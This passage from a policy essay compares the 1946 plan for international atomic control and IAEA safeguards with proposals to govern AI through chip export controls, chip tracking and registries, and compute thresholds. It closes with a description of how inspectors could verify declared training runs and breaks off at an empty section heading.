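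Every known hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, so its makers still need plutonium or enriched uranium. Exporting countries restrict sales of tritium and lithium-6, which hydrogen bombs use, but IAEA inspectors do not keep accounts of either because a country cannot make a bomb from these materials alone.

The hydrogen bomb did upset the assumption that uranium 238 was harmless. Fast neutrons from fusion can split it, and in many hydrogen bombs it supplies a large share of the energy. The list of materials that could fuel an ordinary atomic bomb has also grown a little. Jones says nobody doubts that neptunium, which also forms in reactors, would work, though no country is known to have used it.

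The greater change was that a small evasion could do more damage. A country would need far fewer hydrogen bombs than atomic bombs to influence a war, which undercuts the consultants' estimate of at least a year's warning.

### National plants under inspection

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology under international supervision, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. It helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, made such checks nearly universal. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspection. In return they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the five promise to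 negotiate towards disarmament.

The treaty does not forbid members from enriching uranium or separating plutonium, so countries may lawfully own the plants that the consultants most wanted to take from them, as long as they declare those plants.

Inspectors mostly keep accounts of nuclear material. Plant operators report what comes in and goes out, and the IAEA checks their figures with measurements, seals and cameras. Its basic unit is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses. The table compares the IAEA's traditional goals for how quickly to detect a diversion with its estimates of how long a country would need to turn the material into the metal core of a weapon.

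| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make a metal core | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Days to weeks | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more) | 25 kg of uranium 235 | Days to weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium 235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

For the two most dangerous materials, a country could finish the core before the inspectors are due to notice the loss. It would need to have everything else ready beforehand, including a design and explosives, but the 1946 estimates of one to three years seem long by comparison. Large plants are also hard to measure accurately. If a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Cameras and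 seals help, but the accounts alone could not show that a bomb's worth was missing.

Inspectors also cannot find undeclared plants by checking accounts of declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq, an NPT member whose declared sites they had been visiting, had been running a large secret enrichment programme. One of its methods used big electromagnets. The United States had used the same method at Oak Ridge during the Second World War, then abandoned it as inefficient. The IAEA responded to the discovery with the Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, though countries can choose whether to sign it.

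Still, inspection has done better than the consultants predicted. They expected national ownership of dangerous plants to badly damage relations between countries everywhere, but it has done so only in some places. About thirty countries run nuclear power stations, and nine have nuclear weapons. Of those nine, only North Korea built its weapons after joining the NPT, and it announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Inspection is only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons, because many others had allies to protect them or did not want a bomb.

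### Did the safe label spread the bomb?

Critics of this system argue that calling some nuclear work peaceful helped to spread the means of making weapons. Their best example is India, which received a research reactor from Canada and heavy water to run it from the United States, both for peaceful purposes, and used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear explosion in 1974. Exporters also trained thousands of foreign scientists and engineers. A country could go a long way towards a bomb this way without breaking any rules, and decide later whether to take the last step.

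A defender of the 1946 line can answer that the consultants would have classed India's reactor as dangerous, because it ran on natural uranium and made plutonium in useful amounts. Governments that exported such reactors under a promise of peaceful use relied on the owner's intentions, which the consultants had tried to avoid doing. Supporters of the present system argue that without access to reactors and fuel, many countries would have had little reason to accept inspectors, and some would have built their own plants in secret.

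Both replies have some merit, but neither deals with training. The consultants defined safe work by the materials it supplied, and someone who learns to handle radioactive material in a safe laboratory can use that skill elsewhere. Their plan could tolerate this because knowledge is no use for building a bomb without uranium or plutonium. Once countries could own enrichment plants, a skilled workforce reduced the time they needed to build one.

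### Iran's enrichment

The United States supplied Iran's first research reactor in the 1960s, and Iran has belonged to the NPT since it took effect. In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. The discovery alone would have proved a violation under the 1946 plan, which would have barred countries from running their own enrichment plants. The NPT let Iran declare the plant, admit inspectors and carry on, and governments spent the next two decades arguing about the plant's purpose.

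In 2015 Iran agreed to limit uranium enrichment to 3.67% and keep only a small stock, which would leave it about a year away from enough material for a bomb. The United States left the agreement in 2018. By 2021 Iran was enriching some uranium to 60%, far beyond what power stations need, though the NPT sets no limit on enrichment levels.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites, and in the quarter before the IAEA's November 2026 meeting they visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the war that began in February 2026 brought further attacks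 on nuclear facilities. By June the IAEA was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" in Iran, according to a confidential agency report quoted in Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026).

The uranium itself is still unaccounted for. International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026) puts the stockpile at 441 kilograms. At 60% enrichment, that would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium 235, more than ten significant quantities. About 98 to 99% of the enrichment work needed to reach 90% would already be done. Iranian officials refuse to send the uranium abroad, and Trump has said no deal is needed.

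A small hidden plant might be enough to finish the enrichment, and it is far easier to lose track of than Oak Ridge was. The IAEA cannot locate one that Iran has told it about. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a network of tunnels, and the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, thinks much of the most highly enriched uranium is there too.

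Inspectors had measured Iran's stock and reported its growth for years, so other governments had warning and time to act. They bombed the plants. Iran then shut the inspectors out, and the outside world knew less than before. The consultants had wanted early warning so that countries could respond, but said little about what the response should be.

Iran could also leave the NPT with only three months' notice. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that members of parliament were debating this in November 2026. Ten days later a foreign ministry spokesman said that Iran had made no decision, according to *МИД Ирана* (2026) from the Russian state outlet RT. A country that leaves keeps whatever plants and skills it acquired as a member. Under the 1946 plan, it would first have had to seize the plants from the authority, in full view of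 the authority's staff.

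## AI chips and the factories that make them

The 1946 plan started at the uranium mine because nobody could build a bomb without uranium. The nearest equivalent in AI is the chip. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that both technologies depend on finite physical inputs: enriched uranium or plutonium for a nuclear explosion, and advanced processors for a large AI model. Chips are more like enriched uranium than ore. They consist mostly of silicon, which comes from sand. No authority could ration sand, but the ability to turn it into processors is scarce.

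### From silicon to server

A chip factory builds circuits on a thin disc of silicon by projecting patterns onto it with light, one layer at a time. Light with a shorter wavelength can draw finer patterns. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and the Dutch government does not let the company sell them to China. Older "immersion" machines use deep ultraviolet light at 193 nanometres. A factory can still make fairly advanced chips with them by printing a layer in several passes, though this takes longer and ruins more chips. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, works this way. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that Congress is likely to pass the MATCH Act, which would ban exports of ASML's immersion machines to China too.

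An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked next to the processor so that data reaches it quickly. SK Hynix, one of the three main suppliers, made more than half of this memory in 2025. Another plant joins the memory to the processor, and a company such as Supermicro or Dell builds the result into a server.

The total computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had the computing power of 2 million H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit.

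China produces far less computing power. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an average of estimates from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s. The H200 does as much arithmetic per second as the H100 but has better memory. Measured by arithmetic per second, Broadcom shipped about five times as much computing power in one quarter as Huawei was expected to produce all year. The post rates Huawei's Ascend 910C at 60% of an H100 and forecasts that Huawei will not have a chip close to the H200 until the end of 2027. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory probably holds China back more than a shortage of processors does.

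For now, a few countries allied to the United States could count or withhold most of the world's AI chips, but a worldwide authority would also have to cover China's factories.

### What counts as an AI chip

Unlike uranium, which a chemist can identify, AI chips differ from other processors only by degree, so a law needs a numerical threshold to separate them. The most developed legal definition is in the US export rules. Their main measure is "total processing performance", which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation.

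Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with. Many chips perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length stops a maker from changing the score by quoting the speed at a different bit length. The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 989 × 16 = 15,824. It performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives nearly the same score, 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second and scores 148 × 16 = 2,368.

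The first limits, in October 2022, applied to chips that scored 4,800 or more and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia slowed the links between its chips without reducing their arithmetic speed, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the US government dropped the condition about links, which put both chips over the limit.

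| Nvidia chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Score | Link speed (GB/s) | Sale to China under US rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | Free until October 2023 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | Free until April 2025 |
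| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

The 2023 rule also added a second measure, performance density, to catch smaller chips that a buyer might combine in large numbers. Performance density is the chip's score divided by its area in square millimetres. A chip scoring between 2,400 and 4,800 was exempt only if its density was below 1.6, and one scoring between 1,600 and 2,400 only if its density was below 3.2. The H20 scores 2,368 and has an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, so it fell just below both the 2,400 score threshold and the 3.2 density limit.

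The H20 also has faster memory than the H100, and memory often limits how quickly a model can answer users. It was therefore a poor chip for training but a good one for inference, and the score did not reflect this. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the US government began requiring licences for them in April 2025. The rules also covered a gaming card, the RTX 4090, which scored about 5,300, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China that scored just under 4,800.

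A limit like this does well on the first of the five tests, because an inspector can look up a chip's score without asking what its owner wants it for. But designers can aim just below any limit, and governments can move it for reasons unrelated to danger. In January 2026 the US government began to consider licences for sales to China of chips that score below 21,000 and have memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, as does AMD's MI325X, which scores about 20,900. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. These chips are still powerful. IFP found that 18 of the 20 strongest publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips of the H200's generation.

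*Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

The latest US rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to qualifying US-headquartered companies. The rule also requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Factories already had to presume that an advanced chip was restricted if its designer was not on an approved list. The rule gives them fewer ways to show that a chip is not restricted.

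The part about data centres is the hardest to check. An inspector can recognise a forbidden export from the chip and its destination, but renting a chip in Malaysia to a different customer can be a violation even if the chip never leaves the country.

### Counting and locating chips

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes a registry of advanced chips in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Each chip would have a unique identity number, and makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer from the factory until the chip is destroyed. If a chip went missing, its last recorded holder would be responsible. Random audits would compare the records with the chips in data centres. Belfield thinks a basic registry could work with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. None of them is Chinese, so the registry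 would not include Huawei's chips.

Chips are also easy to move. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who worked with colleagues to assess whether methods of locating a chip were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only visits by inspectors and "ping-based" checks met all four criteria. Video inspections, mailing in chips, inventory software and satellite positioning all fell short on security.

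In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it can be at most 200 kilometres away, because the signal has to go there and back. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. Belfield puts the extra delay for a chip diverted from Europe to China at a few microseconds. It would actually be tens of milliseconds, so the check is easier than he suggests. The check still depends on the code stored in the chip staying secret, since a thief who extracted it could have another machine answer from the right place. It also gets no reply from a chip that is switched off.

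Feldgoise's team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. The team still recommends visits as a follow-up.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some such check on exported chips. The US chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's staff told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the March version allows "periodic" inspections without requiring surprise ones, so an owner could move chips before the inspectors arrived. The government would also have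 up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement.

The bill covers chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. An international authority would also have to track chips in the United States, where many of the largest data centres are, and Congress has shown no sign of wanting that.

Current enforcement fails to stop large-scale chip smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. Epoch combined an estimate based on reports of chips leaving lawful supply chains with another based on the black market inside China. Publicly alleged cases account for almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and Epoch considered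 rates from 10% to 80%.

Customs records are another sign that restricted chips may be reaching China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, identified three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China, including direct purchases by universities and research institutes.

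In the largest case by value so far, US prosecutors accuse several Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent many of them on to China. In another case, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI, the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the missing chips went to China.

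Those 50,000 missing processors had the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, enough for the hypothetical training run described earlier, which used 100,000 chips of roughly that strength. If a chip inspectorate had a "significant quantity" like the IAEA's, the processors missing from this one customer's accounts would have amounted to one significant quantity.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions about Megaspeed before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. Nvidia had long denied that smugglers were taking its most advanced chips to China, but Huang told the senators, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed. Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia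 to look at some of its chips, and stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang said Nvidia follows the export rules but cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain, and that it was learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates from the media.

He gave no figure for how many chips had been diverted. Chris McGuire, the Council on Foreign Relations expert who reviewed the testimony, adds that Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after June 2025. Sellers had not needed a licence to supply Megaspeed because it was nominally a Singaporean company.

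The case shows that a chipmaker may know little about a chip after selling it. It is weaker evidence about what a registry could do, because no compulsory registry existed and Nvidia had commercial reasons not to investigate too closely. Still, smuggling on this scale means that an authority starting work today would be unable to find a large number of existing chips.

### Can anyone withhold the input?

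In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) give three reasons for doubting that better tracking would make the comparison with uranium valid.

First, AI is general-purpose. The most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI has uses throughout the economy, most of them commercial, and anyone can download and modify many advanced models. Horowitz and Kahn accept that AI might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, but they point out that training more physics PhDs might too, and governments do not regulate physics degrees like weapons.

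Horowitz and Kahn's second argument is about excludability, or how far access to a resource can be restricted. The nuclear system works as an export cartel, which must control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere. They think AI has no such input. Chips come closest, but smugglers already get around the controls. The dominance of TSMC, ASML and Nvidia is also temporary, because export controls give China a strong reason to build substitutes. Somewhat less advanced chipmaking skills are already spreading. Better algorithms can replace some of the chips, and the current reliance on huge amounts of compute may not last. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) similarly argues that "any single point of control will be circumvented".

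Finally, they argue that a country gains strategically from AI by degrees, as it does from electricity or better engines, whereas even one crude nuclear weapon changes its position. They concede that superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, might give its first owner a lasting advantage, but call the idea ambiguous and unproven. They would rather build on bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization that set standards for widely available technologies.

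Belfield's paper, from September 2024, predates their essay but contains a reply to the second argument. He is concerned only with frontier AI, meaning the largest models yet trained. Developing these takes enormous, visible and expensive equipment, so regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas each of the nuclear-related goods on one international export list has between 6 and 59. He expects the barriers to last because companies spent decades and trillions of dollars building this supply chain. He thinks a single frontier training run could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power by 2030.

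Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less attractive if larger training runs stopped producing better models, if algorithms improved greatly, or if developers could spread training over many distant sites. The two sides therefore agree more than they seem to, and differ mainly over which AI needs control. If only the few most capable models are dangerous, controls can block access to the chips needed to make them, at least while Huawei produces so much less than its foreign rivals. If last year's models are dangerous too, controls mostly delay their development, because making models that capable takes fewer chips each year.

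Horowitz and Kahn also overstate the contrast between chips and nuclear materials. Uranium is common, and countries without bombs mostly lack the plants to process it. Centrifuges made those plants smaller and cheaper, and older lithography machines could do something similar for chips if Chinese engineers keep getting better results from them.

Their third argument, which is harder to answer, is that there is no specific number of chips at which a country becomes dangerous. The IAEA can define a "significant quantity" of nuclear material because physics sets a rough minimum for a bomb. Any limit on chip stocks would instead depend on a judgement about which models are dangerous.

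### What an authority would need to own

Under the 1946 plan, the international authority would have owned or leased the mines. The equivalent for AI would be to own the factories that make advanced chips. The authority could then count every chip as it was made and decide how many to make. But it would also take over a lot of harmless business, because these factories also make chips for things like phones and laptops. Belfield and his co-authors estimate that AI chips are less than 1% of the chips made with advanced processes.

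An international authority that owned the chip factories would still not have the chips already sold. The world total was around 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, if 660,000 is about 3% of it. If the authority stopped or slowed production, these older chips would stay competitive, and a hidden stock of them would become more valuable. Belfield argues that stockpiles are of limited use because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive, but this assumes that everyone else keeps buying new chips.

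The 1946 consultants hoped to reduce the risk of seizure by spreading nuclear plants among countries. TSMC's most advanced chip factories, however, are concentrated in Taiwan, and other countries have few equivalents. A country that seized them would struggle to run them for long without parts and service from ASML, but it could stop everyone else from using them.

Alternatively, the authority could own the chips and lease them out, as the 1946 plan would have leased reactor fuel. The lease could give the authority's staff the right to enter data centres, and customers would have no right to resell the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic already rent most of their hardware, so they might not object to renting from the authority. The cloud companies that own the hardware now would object strongly, and someone would have to pay for millions of chips. Legal ownership also wouldn't stop a host government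 from keeping the chips if it expelled the authority's staff.

Tracking is the least demanding of the three. If every factory had to register its AI chips, possessing an unregistered one would be a violation regardless of its use. Finding one would serve as a warning, much as finding a secret uranium mine would have under the 1946 plan for international atomic control, but the authority would not need to own anything. It would need inspectors in a few factories to verify the initial count, followed by location checks and surprise audits. A secret factory for leading chips would be hard to build because it would need ASML's machines and many billions of dollars.

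Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would go further and combine tracking with production limits and restrictions built into the chips. For example, a chip might stop working after a set number of operations or need a new licence to keep running. The researchers acknowledge that not all of these mechanisms are ready. To limit production, an authority would need the power to set quotas but would not have to own the factories.

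Location tracking alone can't show what a chip is being used for. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises this objection to the US proposals. A processor in Singapore might be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same in both cases.

The biggest difference between AI chips and the uranium of 1946 is that uranium had few commercial uses. The chips that train the largest models are also used to answer customers' questions, forecast the weather and search for new drugs. Removing all of them would leave very little useful activity to satisfy the "useful remainder" test.

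A denatured chip, which could do small jobs but not join a large training cluster, might help. Belfield suggests making one by slowing the links between chips. Nvidia slowed them somewhat in its H800, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek adapted its software to the slower links and trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024. A much tighter limit would be harder to work around, but it would also hamper the lawful use of large models, which often run on many linked chips. Without denatured chips, an authority that wanted to leave the safe work to others would have to let them keep ordinary chips and find a way to check what they were running.

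## Large training runs

An authority that lets companies keep ordinary AI chips must still decide which uses to prohibit. Most proposals would prohibit large training runs. Every leading model so far began with one. If the authority reserved such runs for itself, a run anywhere else would be a violation, as a private uranium mine would have been under the 1946 plan.

### Estimating the size of a run

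A simple formula estimates how much compute it takes to pre-train a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

The weights are often called parameters, and a token is a word or a fragment of one. When the model reads a token, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds four more. For a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives

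6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, had roughly these dimensions, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took just under 10^25 FLOP. Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token, and only those weights count toward training compute. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for each token, so an inspector who relied on the file size would overestimate its training compute about 18-fold.

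Compute also equals the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the length of the run, as in the earlier example of a 116-day run. Suppose a developer trains for 90 days on H100s. Each chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second but runs at 40% of that in practice, partly because it spends time waiting for data. In 90 days it performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations. Including its share of the power for the server and cooling, it draws about 1.4 kilowatts.

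| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed for 90 days | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.45 |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 |
| 5 × 10^26 (about the size of Grok 4's) | 160,000 | 225 |

The smallest of these runs needs forty servers with eight chips each, which would fit in one large room and use as much electricity as about 360 American homes. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs a hundred times as much equipment and power, so it is much harder to hide. A lower threshold covers more models that might be dangerous, but makes violations harder to detect.

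A violator could use even fewer chips and less power by training for longer. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 800 chips and 1.1 megawatts if it lasts 360 days. Lawful developers have been lengthening their runs too, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training. Newer chips do more arithmetic than an H100 for the same electricity, so the figures in the table will also shrink with each generation.

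### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union and California already use compute thresholds, though neither forbids anyone to cross one.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Law | What developers above it must do |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23, if the model generates language, or makes images or video from text | EU AI Act | Keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data |
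| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Also notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks |

The 10^23 figure is a guideline, and the Commission allows exceptions in both directions. At 10^25, EU law presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer can contest this by arguing that its model is less capable than expected for its compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced models.

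Both laws count compute used after the first training run. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that SB 53 adds the compute for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. The EU also counts the compute used to generate artificial training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* (2025). Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that if a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one (distillation), the EU adds the compute that went into the large model. Otherwise a developer could train a huge model, distil it and declare only the much smaller amount of compute used for distillation.

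The EU is more lenient when one company modifies another's model. The modifying company normally takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the company could normally use almost 10^25 FLOP for further training without taking on those duties.

A compute threshold is therefore less exact than it looks. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025) describes two ways to estimate compute, similar to the two above, and a permitted error of 30%. A developer could report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25. This hardly matters if crossing the threshold means more paperwork, but if it meant breaking an international treaty, governments would want a safety margin and a much longer list of which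 computation counts toward the total.

These laws also depend on developers to report themselves, so they would not reveal a training run that a government was hiding from its rivals. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. SB 53 covers companies that have "trained or initiated the training" of a model above its threshold, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

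The number of models above the thresholds is growing quickly. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and it could not rule out another 22 that it suspected were smaller. The 33 included models from the French company Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco, so an authority that reserved all such runs for itself would take work away from more than a few large American companies. Only two of the models, Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26 FLOP.

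Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2027 were 10 and 80. The projection counts only models with their own large training run, so variants made by post-training would add to the total. If it is roughly right, California's threshold will soon cover year-old models as well as the most advanced ones.

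The 1946 consultants never settled who should move their line between dangerous and safe activities, and the EU and California have given that power to different bodies. The European Commission's *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the EU threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. An early version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust which developers it covered. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, lawmakers removed this power and asked for annual recommendations instead, so the legislature must now make any change.

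### Checking what the chips did

Under a treaty, outsiders would have to check the figures that companies report for their training runs. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out the first detailed scheme for doing this. (Chinchilla is a language model.) For example, a company with 10,000 H100s might say that for 90 days it used a third of them to train a model with 10^25 FLOP and the rest to serve customers. Inspectors would want to know whether it really used all 10,000 on a run three times that size.

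Inspectors start with the company's declaration, which gives the number of chips, the dates, the size of the model and the amount of training data. Multiplying the number of model weights by the number of training tokens by six should give about the same compute as multiplying the number of chips by their speed by the running time. If the company rents the chips, their owner can file a separate declaration for the inspectors to compare. These checks catch careless false declarations, but a company that lies carefully will submit figures that are consistent.

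The next check uses records from the chips. Under Shavit's scheme, built-in software occasionally saves a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights in the chip's memory. Nobody can reconstruct the model from the fingerprint, but the company cannot later claim that the chip held different weights. Inspectors pick chips at random, read their logs and ask the company to explain each fingerprint.

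To show inspectors what it trained, a company needs a transcript of the training run, with the code, the training data in order and copies of the model saved along the way. The inspectors choose two successive copies and repeat the training between them. If the transcript is accurate, they should get nearly the same weights as the second copy, and the fingerprints of weights recorded by the chips should match weights that occur in the run. A company that had trained a different model would have to invent a complete false transcript leading to the weights its chips had recorded.

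Repeating 1% of a 10^25 FLOP training run would take 320 H100s about nine days. Both sides would have to trust the computers used, because the company would not want inspectors to take its model and the inspectors would not want the company to tamper with the test. Rounding differences between chips can change the result slightly, so the inspectors would have to accept a near match and be sure that nobody could pass off a forgery as one.

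Random sampling works well against large runs. If a run used *n* of the world's *N* chips, the chance that a sample of *s* chips misses all of them is (1 − *n*/*N*)^*s*. For a 90% chance of finding at least one, inspectors need to sample about 2.3 × *N*/*n* chips. If they could sample from all of the roughly 22 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, and those were all H100s, they would need about 1,600 samples to have that chance of finding a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP. They would need about 16,000 samples for a run of 10^25 FLOP and 160,000 for one of 10^24 FLOP.

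Shavit estimated that looking for runs of 10^25 FLOP would take about 232 inspectors. In 1946 the consultants thought a single diffusion plant would need 300. Shavit's number would probably be higher now, because the world has far more chips than in 2023, but the estimate suggests that staffing is not the main obstacle. But sampling cannot find chips that are missing from the register. The chips smuggled into China, equivalent to about 660,000 H100s, would be enough for about twenty runs of 10^26 FLOP at once.

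The inspectors also have to check the chips that were supposedly serving customers. If no one but the authority could do large training runs, this would be most of their work. They could rerun a sample of customers' requests on the declared model and compare the answers. The company would therefore have to store the requests securely, including any private information in them.

Finally, inspectors can use evidence that does not depend on the company's records. Power meters show roughly how hard the chips worked, and the declared jobs should account for all of that work. Traffic between chips can help distinguish a large training run from serving customers, because training keeps chips across the whole cluster exchanging updates, whereas small groups of chips can answer customers separately. Satellite images and building permits, which Epoch AI already uses to track large data centres, can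 reveal a site and its approximate capacity but much less about what its chips are doing.

### What would work today

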